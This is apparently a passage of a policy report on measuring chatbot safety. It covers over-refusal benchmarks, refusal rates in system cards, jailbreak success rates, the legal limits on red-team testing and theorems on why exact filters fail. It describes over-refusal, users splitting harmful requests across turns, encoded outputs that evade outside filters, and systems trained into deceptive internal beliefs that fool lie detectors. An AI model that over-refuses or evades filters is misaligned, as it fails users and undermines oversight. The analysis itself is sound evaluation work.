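AILuminate has no prompts that a system must answer, so a chatbot that refused everything would score very well. Other tests measure over-refusal. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a program. It also has 200 harmful prompts for contrast. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 harmless prompts that look suspicious, which models produced by rewriting harmful requests. It includes a subset of roughly 1,000 prompts that models refused especially often.

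These prompts are deliberately difficult, so a model that refuses 10 per cent of them won't refuse 10 per cent of its users' requests. The tests are better for comparing different models, or two versions of the same model.

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published on 1 December, includes a new index that combines five evaluations, one of them a version of OR-Bench, and covered 56 models at launch. The index measures how often models refuse harmful requests and how often they answer harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. A single score can hide large differences. If refusals counted twice as much, a model that refused 95 per cent of harmful requests and answered 70 per cent of harmless ones would score 86.7. So would a model that refused 85 per cent and answered 90 per cent, although the first model would leave three times as many harmless requests unanswered.

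Artificial Analysis simulates a motivated person who wants harmful help. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally without separate safety classifiers, because such a person could leave those out. This is sensible for measuring misuse, but it understates the protection in a company's customer-service product that combines an open model with filters.

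### What the newest system cards report

Developers publish most of their own results in system cards, which describe a new model and the tests it went through. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests. It responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

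As with China's qualified rate, an average can make a serious weakness in one subject look small. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, responded harmlessly to 97.84 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 99.27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary by hugobowne. Nearly all of the gap came from requests about illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of these, and Opus 4.6 on less than 5 per cent.

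Mythos Preview also refused only 0.06 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 0.71 per cent for Opus 4.6. It may simply have refused less often overall, which would explain both results. Improving one rate can worsen the other, though it doesn't always. Anthropic found that in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

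These percentages come from single requests on sensitive subjects, written for the test, so they do not measure rates across all conversations or results against skilled attackers. The model's refusal rate also excludes requests blocked by separate filters. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily gave its cybersecurity safeguards a wider margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce the classifiers' false positives, so a security researcher may find the service stricter than the model's refusal rate suggests.

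How well a model handles harmful requests also depends on how people reach it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled them better on the company's website, where the standing instructions include safety rules, than through the programming interface without such instructions. It also reports that changes to the website's instructions largely dealt with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5's weaknesses on suicide, self-harm and child safety. Another company that builds a product on the same model does not automatically get those instructions, so it needs to test its own product.

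### One request or a whole conversation

A user can spread a harmful project over many messages, each of which seems harmless on its own. AILuminate's main test cannot check whether a filter catches this because each test conversation has only one prompt and one answer.

The results for Opus 5.5 suggest that a regulator who sees only single-request tests could miss problems that appear in longer conversations. On single requests, the model's main weakness was illegal substances. In longer conversations, Anthropic found that the model had become worse at handling requests about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations, but better at handling those about biological weapons.

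Tests that run over a whole conversation are harder to carry out. Each new message should respond to the system's last answer, so a person or another model has to play the user instead of working from a fixed list of prompts. A small change early in the conversation can also lead to a completely different ending.

### Ordinary users and determined ones

Most people give up after a refusal, but a few reword the request or look for a known trick. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes tests of leading models by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers those who persist. It measures the chance that a single attempt with a jailbreak gets help with chemical weapons. That chance was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026.

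If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once about half the time against the first model and 95 per cent of the time against the second. In reality they are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and providers may suspend them. Even so, judging the risk requires knowing the number of attempts as well as the success rate per attempt.

Both figures are compatible with a failure rate close to zero in ordinary use. A law on "reasonably foreseeable" misuse concerns both groups, so a provider should report separate results for careless users, people who ask directly for forbidden material, and people who try to defeat the safeguards.

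### Results in other languages

A filter trained mostly on English may miss the same content in another language. The 2024 paper *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* tested guard models on seven datasets in more than ten languages and concluded that they were still ineffective at handling harmful text across languages. Developers have since built guard models for many more languages, including Qwen3Guard, which supports 119 languages and dialects. But the number of supported languages does not show how accurate a filter is in each.

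Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview hardly differed between the seven languages it tested: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. This is encouraging for the model's own refusals, but only English and French are among the EU's 24 official languages, so a regulator in Estonia or Greece learns little about how well the safeguards work for local users. AILuminate publishes results in the same two languages.

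Translating an English test is an easy start, but it will miss local slang, insults and the names of local drugs. A translated prompt can also sound unlike anything a user would write.

### Tests that leak and tests that become too easy

If developers train a model on a public test's questions, even by accident, its score may rise even though it does no better on new questions. Test builders respond by keeping questions private, as Gray Swan does for its benchmarks. Artificial Analysis raised the private share of its Decision Index from 25 to 45 per cent in November 2026. MLCommons publishes half of its prompts for practice and keeps the other half for official tests.

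If the test questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are fair or correctly labeled. Publishing a sample and letting an independent auditor see the rest would solve much of this problem.

Old tests also stop distinguishing good systems from better ones. Artificial Analysis removed WildGuardTest, a public test of harmful prompts and answers, from its index because so many models scored close to the maximum. The review *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* described Anthropic's test of harmful requests as saturated when Opus 4.5 scored 99.78 per cent. The reviewer considered it more informative that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests, up from 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

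### Benchmark categories and the law

Even a difficult, private test may not measure what matters to a court. AILuminate applies the same definitions everywhere, and they include some content that is legal and leave out some that is illegal.

| Output | Under AILuminate's definitions | In law |
|---|---|---|
| Pornographic text written for an adult | Violation | Often lawful |
| Financial advice without a disclaimer | Violation | Often lawful |
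| A false claim that a company runs scams | Not defamation, which covers only living people | Can be unlawful |
| A damaging claim about a person that nobody can prove or disprove | Not defamation, which must be verifiably false | Can be unlawful in England, where the defendant has to prove truth |

The test builders had good reasons for these choices. A common standard lets buyers compare products, and a judge model can't apply every country's defamation law. But a provider could earn a top grade even if its chatbot regularly made the kind of claim about a company for which the Munich court held Google liable.

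These benchmarks are even less suited to testing compliance with the EU ban on intimate images, because they assess text answers. AILuminate can include an image in the prompt, but tests of image generation are still in development. Artificial Analysis lists non-consensual sexual imagery as a subject for future versions. It chose to begin with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and left out subjects where the right response depends on judgement or context. A provider that wants to show compliance with the ban therefore has to build its own test around the law's definitions, including cases that a filter should let through, such as cartoons and covered bodies.

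### When providers grade themselves

The company that writes a system card usually chooses the questions, runs the tests and decides what to publish. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that much of Anthropic's evaluation had become automated, with Claude judging Claude. A judge built from the same model may share its blind spots. He also criticised the company for relying largely on impressions once its formal tests had become too easy.

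System cards contain many unflattering results. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, tested as a coding and computer-use agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A company seeking only good publicity would have left that out. But readers can't tell what else the company tested, and a competitor may be less candid.

Outside testing helps only with the questions the tester examines. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 over ten business days before its release. It tested whether the model could speed up AI research and did not examine refusals or illegal content. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A reader told only that the model was "independently evaluated" would not know about these limits.

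### Tests that can themselves be crimes

To learn whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material, a tester has to ask for it, and if the safeguard fails, the generator creates an illegal image. In the United Kingdom, making, possessing or distributing such images is a crime even when AI generates them. *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*, in Today's Family Lawyer, reports that this liability kept developers from safety testing.

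Under Recital 13 of the European Union regulation, the new ban should not prevent the use of a system where national law recognises a "without right" defence. The term comes from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse and refers to conduct that a country permits. The recital includes legitimate red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat safeguards, and evaluating whether a system complies with the ban.

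The exception is of limited help because it depends on national law, and recital 15 leaves prosecution under criminal law possible. A tester in a country without a suitable defence could comply with the AI Act and still commit a crime. Lawmakers could have avoided this uncertainty by requiring every member state to permit authorised tests.

Recital 13 has no similar exception for intimate images of adults, but testers have less need for one. The ban covers only material made without consent, so they can use photographs of adults who have explicitly agreed.

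In November 2025 the United Kingdom government announced an amendment that would authorise technology firms and child safety charities to test, before release, whether models can generate child sexual abuse imagery, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the testing would also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

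The Crime and Policing Act 2026 includes the resulting testing defence but leaves its terms to later regulations. A developer needs authorisation under those regulations to use the defence. The UK government argued that regulations can contain more detail and are easier to adapt. Ministers can attach safety conditions, and the government wanted the power to create an offence, punishable by a fine, for authorised testers who seriously break them. It also planned a group of experts to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers who may find the work distressing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

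The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) contains defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, but none for a company's own safety research. A researcher who retrained an open model to find out how easily it could produce such images might therefore create the kind of tool the offence covers. According to the UK government's factsheet on the law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), ministers can use the testing defence to let relevant organisations possess these tools for an appropriate purpose.

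Without permission, a provider can still test part of its protection. It can switch off the image generator, send forbidden requests to the prompt filter, and count how many the filter stops. It can separately check whether the generator refuses sexual images of fictional adults. Neither test shows what the complete system would generate if a forbidden request got through.

### What the UK AI Security Institute recommends

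The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* in 2025. It recommends that a developer:

1. state what the safeguards must achieve, including whom they should stop and from doing what;
2. describe the safeguards it plans to use;
3. collect and document evidence on whether they are sufficient;
4. plan how to reassess them after release;
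5. justify why the evidence and the plan are good enough.

A company that sets its requirement after seeing the test results can always choose one that it meets. The provider of an image service might instead decide before testing that someone without technical skills should fail to obtain a forbidden picture of a real person in at least 99 out of 100 one-hour sessions. It could then have outside testers run such sessions, and compare their results with the target. An AILuminate grade could not replace this test because it is based on single text prompts.

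Testing a filter after release is as important as testing it before, because a new jailbreak can quickly invalidate earlier results. The provider should decide in advance what would trigger another test, such as a published attack, a rise in complaints or a new editing feature.

The institute wrote these principles for deliberate misuse, so they contain no target for false blocks. A provider can apply the same five steps to false blocks by adding a second requirement at the start, for example that the filter block no more than one in 1,000 lawful requests in a random sample of the provider's traffic.

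## What can no filter guarantee?

A provider can lower its filter's error rate with better training data, a larger classifier or a second check. For many legal rules, however, it cannot bring the rate to zero, because whether an output is unlawful depends on facts that the output does not contain.

### One sentence about Clara Voss

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Clara Voss defrauded her investors." The table shows how courts would typically treat that sentence, though defamation law varies. In every row after the first, the accusation is false or nobody can prove it.

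| Fact | Probably lawful | Possibly unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A court has convicted Voss of the fraud | Voss took nothing |
| Consent | Voss agreed to play the fraudster in a training exercise | Nobody asked her |
| Recipient | Only Voss reads the sentence | Her customers read it |
| Purpose | An investor honestly reports a suspicion to the police | A competitor wants to ruin her business |
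| Country | The United States, where the person accused often has to prove that the claim is false | England, where the publisher normally has to prove that it is true |

If nobody can prove or disprove the fraud, Voss might win her case in London and lose it in New York over the same text. The outcome for that text can also change over time, since an appeal court may overturn her conviction next year.

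A filter that receives only the text cannot tell these cases apart. Suppose a service produces 1,000 accusations of this kind about people on whom it has no information, and 300 of them are unlawful. The filter misses 300 if it passes them all and wrongly blocks 700 if it blocks them all. Choosing at random gives, on average, between 300 and 700 errors. In general, if a share *q* of such outputs is unlawful and the text gives no clue which ones, the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*, however large the model.

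A provider could help its filter judge whether an output is lawful by letting it search court records, estimate the user's country and ask what the text is for. But users can lie about their purpose, and many court records are not online. Predicting who will read the text is even harder, because a user may post a private answer on a public forum a week after the filter has passed it. The position paper *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* notes that AI rules differ between countries and that privacy can matter less inside a company than in public. A provider with one worldwide filter therefore has to apply the strictest rule everywhere or accept that some outputs will be unlawful somewhere.

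### When can a filter be exact?

Amer and colleagues leave out this problem. They assume that someone has already sorted every possible text into forbidden and permitted, and ask whether a filter could then enforce the result without error. They use these terms:

- A *policy* is the set of all forbidden outputs.
- A *guard* is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always finishes by either blocking or passing the output.
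- A *full generator* is a system that can produce every finite text, each in answer to at least one prompt.
- A policy is *decidable* if some program can take any text and always finish with the right answer to the question "Is this forbidden?"

An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The central theorem is that a full generator has an exact guard if and only if the policy is decidable.

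Half of the proof is easy. If a program can decide the policy, the provider can use that program as the guard.

For the other half, suppose that an exact guard exists and we want to know whether a given text is forbidden. The guard is only guaranteed to be right about a text together with a prompt that can produce it, so we first need to find such a prompt. We try every combination of prompt and seed (the string that settles the generator's random choices) in a fixed order until the generator produces the text. The search may take extremely long, but it must end because a full generator can produce every text. We then give the prompt and the text to the guard, whose verdict is correct. The search and the guard together are a program that decides the policy, so an exact guard cannot exist if no such program can.

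Any guard that enforces an undecidable policy will make infinitely many errors. If it were wrong about only finitely many texts, an engineer could add a list of the exceptions and make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard that catches every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones, and if it never blocks a permitted text, it must miss infinitely many forbidden ones. Using a more capable language model as the guard doesn't remove this limit, because a language model is also a program.

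If a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no auditing program can determine for every possible guard, from its code, whether it will ever let a forbidden text through. An auditor may still be able to prove that a particular guard never will, for example if it blocks everything.

### Banned phrases, arithmetic and computer programs

Whether an exact guard is possible thus depends on the rule.

| Rule | Is an exact guard possible? |
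|---|---|
| Block texts that contain a phrase on a list | Yes |
| Block every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one | No |
| Block programs that would ever delete the user's files | No |
| Block programs that would delete the user's files within their first million steps | Yes |

A program can check for banned phrases by reading the text once. It can also use some context, for example by blocking one word unless another directly follows it. Such a filter enforces its list perfectly, but the list may poorly describe what the legislator wanted to prevent.

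No filter can pass every true statement of arithmetic and block every false one, although many are easy to check. Arithmetic here means statements about whole numbers that use addition and multiplication, such as "No square number is twice another square number, apart from zero." The logician Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, implies that no program can list all the true statements of arithmetic without also listing a false one. If an exact filter existed, a program could list only the true statements, and all of them, by going through every statement and printing those that the filter passed.

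A law against all false output would also cover arithmetic, so no filter could enforce it exactly. This limit has little practical importance, because legislators could exempt arithmetic, and parts of it are decidable anyway, including all statements that use addition but not multiplication. Gödel's theorem also does not explain why a chatbot gets simple facts wrong, such as the capital of Australia, which anyone can check in an atlas.

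The limit on judging programs matters more, since chatbots write a great deal of code. It builds on a 1936 proof by the mathematician Alan Turing that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and vice versa, so the checker would be wrong in both cases.

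For any program *P* that does not touch the user's files, we can write a new program that runs *P* and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files only if *P* stops, so a guard that could recognise every file-deleting program could also tell whether any given *P* stops, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every rule about what programs compute, except rules that permit all programs or none. Amer and colleagues prove a version for rules about the actions programs perform.

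Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, emphasises that the two kinds of mistake are not symmetrical. Anyone who runs a harmful program for long enough will see the forbidden action. But a program that has behaved well for a thousand steps may still misbehave at the next one, and no checking procedure can confirm every safe program as safe. A time limit makes the question decidable, as in the last row of the table, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must use almost the whole time limit on some programs, so it can hardly do better than running them.

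Exact enforcement may still be possible when a program runs. If a monitor can observe and stop every action the program takes, it can block each attempt to delete a file without having to predict anything. A provider can use this method when its chatbot runs code on the provider's own servers. The method doesn't help with the sentence about Clara Voss, because the harm begins when someone reads the text. The monitor would have to judge the sentence before delivering it, which was already the filter's task.

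### Length limits and average errors

Real chatbots have a maximum answer length, so they are not full generators and the theorem does not apply to them. With a length limit, the number of forbidden outputs is finite, so a complete list of them would be an exact guard.

Nobody could write this list, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10^5,000 different answers of 1,000 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. But the theorem does not rule out a shorter program that does the same job. Amer and colleagues prove only that, for an undecidable policy, no single method can produce the matching guard for every length limit. It would therefore be wrong to tell a court that a perfect filter for a particular chatbot has been proved mathematically impossible.

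The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. People use most systems fairly predictably, so some finite collection of texts will account for, say, 99.9 per cent of a system's output. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this collection and blocks everything else lets no forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1 per cent of outputs. Such a guard exists even for an undecidable policy, although someone would have to classify the whole collection correctly to build it. A guard can therefore make infinitely many errors and still have a tiny error rate, because almost all of those errors may concern texts that nobody will ever request.

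For most legal rules, missing facts are a more serious obstacle than undecidability, because they set a minimum for a filter's average error (30 per cent in the Voss example) and affect short, ordinary sentences.

Official statements sometimes overstate the limits of filtering. In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST stated in *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model* that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Taken literally, this is false, because a guardrail that blocks every prompt also blocks every adversarial one.

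The underlying proof also does not establish the claim. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts an argument of Gödel's to show that a checker cannot prove every truth about forbidden prompts. But the truth it cannot prove is about the length of the shortest program that prints a given prompt, which a filter does not need to know to block the prompt. Vassilev extends the result to systems with a limited prompt length, but an exact guard exists in principle for these systems, by the same reasoning as for outputs.

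NIST's practical advice, which does not depend on the proof, is that companies should constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

### When the filter has less computing power than the model

A filter that exists in principle may be too slow to use, so computer scientists and cryptographers have studied what efficient filters can do. Their results do not assume unlimited output length.

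The earlier argument comes from *LLM Censorship* by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023). They applied Rice's theorem to programs written by chatbots, but conceded that it does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They made a separate argument for texts of limited length. If a model can follow any instruction to encode its answer, and the user may know how to decode it, then any harmless-looking text could be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A filter that cannot decode the text has to block everything or nothing. This does not contradict the exact guard for limited outputs, because here whether a text is forbidden depends on what its recipient can do with it, which, like the purpose of an accusation, is a fact outside the text.

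Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion without requiring the user and the model to share a secret. They prove two main results:

- **Prompts.** For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.
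- **Outputs.** For any model, there is another model with a similar running time, and a way of measuring harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

Both results assume that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that its maker can produce quickly but others can open only after a set amount of computing. More computers do not speed this up, because each step requires the previous step's result. The result on prompts also assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but very hard to reverse. Nobody has proved either assumption, but much of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions.

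Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. They think effective filtering needs access to the model's weights and about as much computing as the model itself uses. They therefore want auditors to have access to the weights.

These conclusions go further than the theorems. The proofs show that *some* models, which the researchers designed for the purpose, defeat outside filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, concedes that the models' behavior is contrived but argues that weaknesses which look artificial often turn out to be real. In 2016, for example, a thief used a supposedly theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain to steal more than $60 million.

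That is a good reason for caution, especially for an auditor who has to judge another company's model without seeing inside it. It is weaker evidence about a provider that trained its own model and can examine it. Anthropic's linear probe, for instance, uses numbers from inside Claude, so it is not the kind of outside filter the theorems cover. The theorems therefore leave open whether the probe always works.

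The result on outputs also applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They acknowledge that a filter is trivial to build if harmful outputs are easy to identify. It is usually much easier to tell whether a picture shows a naked person than to predict the long-term effect of a business plan, so a provider has little excuse for failing to check finished pictures. Checking whether the person consented is harder because the filter lacks that information, and more computing power would not supply it.

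### Do worst-case results matter in ordinary use?

A provider might reply that these theorems all concern the worst case, while its customers mostly want recipes and help with emails. Some evidence supports this view. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat the checker, and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". Software engineers have also proved important programs correct, including the core of an operating system, even though no method can do this for every program.

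The reply is right about ordinary users but not about people who look for the worst case on purpose. Amer and colleagues express this with a simple formula. Let *α* be the share of uses that come from an attacker, *σ* the chance that the attacker then obtains a forbidden output, and *λ* the smallest loss that such an output causes. If no use has a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least

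*α* × *σ* × *λ*

Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 2 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs a victim at least €5,000. The expected loss is then at least one cent per use. A service with 10 million uses a day would produce about 20 forbidden outputs and cause at least €100,000 of damage daily. An excellent average result on ordinary prompts would not change this figure.

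The formula also applies to decidable policies, so it does not follow from the impossibility theorem. Finding out how dangerous a system is requires measuring how often attacks succeed. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found that harmful-output rates on adversarial prompts fell as simple filters were allowed more queries to the model, but levelled off above zero. They used keyword rules to classify outputs as harmful.

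The theorems are more useful for judging promises. A company that advertises a filter that catches all harmful code and never blocks harmless code cannot deliver it in general. A legislator who demands such a filter makes the same mistake. The theorems do not show that filters are useless or that a particular system is unsafe.

### Blocking more can also be dangerous

If some errors are unavoidable, accepting only false blocks can still put people at risk. A provider could, for example, block every accusation of fraud against a named person. This would protect Clara Voss from false accusations, but a pensioner who asked whether to invest with a convicted fraudster might get no warning.

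Amer and colleagues object to treating false blocks as merely a loss of usefulness. A filter in a research tool might block the idea that leads to a treatment, and one in a security tool might block the unfamiliar method that reveals a weakness. A filter can even block arguments that would show what is wrong with its own rules. Telling users that a filter exists does not solve this, because they cannot know what they are missing.

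Suppose a law required a filter to stop every forbidden output and pass every permitted output whose absence could hurt someone. If nobody knows in advance which outputs those are, the filter has to pass all permitted outputs. It would then be an exact guard, which the paper's theorem shows is impossible for an undecidable policy and a full generator. A less demanding law could still work, because several different answers may meet the same need. For example, the warning the pensioner needs could be worded in different ways.

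None of this proves that existing filters cause serious harm by blocking too much. The theorem is about the number of texts and does not establish that any of the blocked ones are valuable, and Amer and colleagues present their examples only as possibilities. Still, a provider should examine a sample of the texts it wrongly blocked and try to find out what happened to the people who got no answer.

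### Writing an error rate into the duty

Inspecting outputs cannot, in general, exactly enforce a rule that a system must "never" produce output with a certain meaning or effect. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing such a rule with a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary. The new rule should also name who reviews the errors. Reviewers need enough information, time and authority to change the system, since a person who merely clicks "approve" adds little protection.

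For accusations of crime, such a duty might read as follows:

| Part of the duty | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use | In a random sample of answers about named people, at most one in 10,000 accuses someone of a crime without support in a cited source |
| Adversary | A tester who knows the published attacks and has one working day obtains such an accusation in at most one session in 20 |
| False blocks | The filter blocks at most one in 200 answers that accurately report a conviction |
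| Review | A named team examines every complaint within a week and can change the filter |

A provider can test whether it meets these limits, and a regulator can repeat the test. For ordinary use, about 30,000 answers without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below the limit. The EU's duty to take reasonable and adequate measures specifies no such figures.

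A tolerated error rate has a moral drawback, because the one person in 10,000 whom the system falsely accuses suffers just as much as she would under any other rule. But the rate only has to determine whether the provider took enough care in advance. Even if the provider has met the limit, the law can still give her a right to correction or compensation, much as a car maker that complies with safety standards can still have to pay for an injury.

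Specifying the use and the adversary when setting a tolerated failure rate makes it harder for a provider to pass the test by choosing easy prompts. Legislators could review the rate every year or two to keep pace with technology. They may find it politically impossible to publish any tolerated rate for child sexual abuse material, and would then have to rely on a general duty of care.

A tester measuring the rate lacks the same facts as the filter and can't tell from the sentence "Clara Voss defrauded her investors" alone whether it is true. The example therefore counts accusations that no cited source supports, which a tester can check, rather than unlawful accusations, which often only a court can identify. This measure can err in both directions, because a cited newspaper may have got the story wrong and a true accusation may have no published source.

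## What counts as false?

A regulator that limits how often a system may produce false outputs needs a way to count them. This is difficult for a general-purpose chatbot because the same sentence can be an error in one output and appropriate in another. "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is false, so a chatbot that tells a pupil this has made a mistake. But an accurate English translation of a Spanish article that makes this claim must include it, and a novelist may want an ignorant character to say it.

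### The same sentence in different kinds of writing

An output can be false only about something it asserts, meaning something it presents to the reader as true. Different tasks involve different assertions, and so different errors:

| Output | What it presents as true | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | The world is as described | "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" |
| Summary | The source contains these claims | A claim that the source does not contain |
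| Translation of a false text | Both texts mean the same | Silently correcting the original |
| Fiction or role-play | Nothing about the real world | Continuing the pretence when the user asks a serious question |
| Persuasive draft | The facts it uses | An invented statistic |
| Opinion | Only the facts behind it | "*Titanic* is a dull film that won no Oscars" (it won 11) |
| Forecast | An event has a certain probability | Events with a forecast probability of 70% happen half the time |
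| Answer to a disputed question | The state of the evidence | Presenting one side's view as settled |
| Answer that was true when the training data was collected | It is still true | Naming a minister who has since resigned |

The prompt usually shows which task the user had in mind, but later readers may never see it. If someone asks a chatbot for an imaginary news report about a bank collapse and posts it online, the public reads the fiction as a factual claim. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a system should announce a fictional story before telling it. The announcement would not excuse a falsehood a week later, when the user reasonably thinks the story is over. The announcement protects the user, but anyone can delete it before posting the text.

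A persuasive draft has two audiences: the person who requests it and the people it is meant to persuade. A campaigner who requests a speech against a new airport expects it to be one-sided, so leaving out the airport's benefits is not an error, but inventing a noise measurement is, because it misleads the campaigner as well as the listeners. If the campaigner asked for the invention, it misleads only the listeners, and the problem is closer to misuse than to inaccuracy.

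A single forecast can rarely be called false. If a chatbot gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry, it may still have been right about the probability. A tester has to collect many such forecasts and check whether it rained on about 70 per cent of those days. If it did, the forecasts are well calibrated. Calibration is not enough, because a system that always gives the local average chance of rain is well calibrated but doesn't show which days are more likely to be wet.

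### Fact and opinion in defamation law

Courts have to separate facts from opinions in defamation cases. Austrian courts fined a journalist who had called a chancellor's behaviour immoral and opportunistic but could not prove that it was. In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated his freedom of expression, because value judgements, unlike facts, cannot be proved.

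The US Supreme Court ruled in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a newspaper can be liable for defamation on a matter of public concern only if its statement could be proven false. But the words "in my opinion" do not protect a speaker who implies a false fact.

Under these rules, "Clara Voss is a terrible manager" is usually an opinion, but "In my opinion, Clara Voss took her investors' money" makes a factual claim. A provider therefore can't avoid liability by training its chatbot to begin every accusation with "I think".

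A good first step in sorting outputs is to ask whether evidence could disprove a statement. This test does not settle which evidence should count. Defamation law does not cover most false statements, because they damage nobody's reputation.

### Four standards and three cases

Suppose a chatbot produces these outputs:

- It answers that people first landed on the Moon in 1968. The correct year is 1969.
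- It tells a user that a daily glass of wine protects the heart. Many studies have found less heart disease among light drinkers, but these people also tend to be healthier in other ways, and many genetic studies have found no benefit.
- It faithfully summarises a newspaper article that gives the cost of a bridge as €40 million. The bridge actually cost €14 million.

Whether each output is an error depends on what a tester compares it with:

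| Compared with | Moon landing | Wine | Faithful summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | Error | Not yet known | Error if the summary states the cost as a fact |
| Expert opinion | Error | Error if the chatbot calls it settled | Error if the summary states the cost as a fact |
| A given source | Error if the source has the right year | Depends on the study | Correct |
| What the system itself represents as true | Error if the model represents 1969 as the year | Depends on the model | Error if the summary states as fact a cost that the model represents as wrong |

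Most users care whether an answer matches the facts, but a tester can only check it against evidence. That evidence may be missing or contradictory, and even in arithmetic no program can recognise every truth without also accepting a falsehood. In practice, developers compare answers with reference answers that they call the ground truth, which reflect what their writers believed at the time.

*Expert opinion* is easier to establish and usually right. But most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A chatbot required to agree with expert opinion in 1984 would have had to reject this discovery, which later won them a Nobel Prize. Popular opinion is a worse guide. Evans and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early language model, repeated common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking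 a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The Chinese standard's test of "mainstream perception" does not specify whether expert or popular opinion should prevail.

Checking output against *a given source* is the simplest test, because the tester only has to compare two texts. But output can get a perfect score even when the source is wrong. If an article misstates the cost of a bridge, a summary can truthfully say, "According to the article, the bridge cost €40 million". A reader who wants to know the actual cost would still be misinformed.

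*What the system itself represents as true* is the standard of honesty. Evans and colleagues define it alongside two related properties, where *S* is any statement:

- honest: if the system states *S*, it believes *S*;
- undeluded: if the system believes *S*, then *S* is true;
- truthful: if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. But an honest system can state falsehoods if its beliefs are wrong. A system that has no beliefs and states nothing meets the definitions of honest, undeluded and truthful, so a tester also has to measure how often the system gives a useful answer.

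It is unclear what "believes" means for a language model. Evans and colleagues suggest that a good account of a system's beliefs should predict its behaviour where it performs competently and correspond to the calculations that produce that behaviour. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 95 per cent to "1969" and 5 per cent to "1968", and the software picks "1968". By these criteria the model probably believes 1969, so the answer counts as dishonest even though nothing in the system aimed to deceive.

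A standard based on honesty also has a loophole, because training that rewards both honesty and a profitable falsehood can produce a system that internally represents the falsehood as true. Such a system would pass a lie detector and still mislead its users. This is one reason Evans and colleagues prefer to check statements against the facts.

### Falsehoods, guesses, lies and omissions

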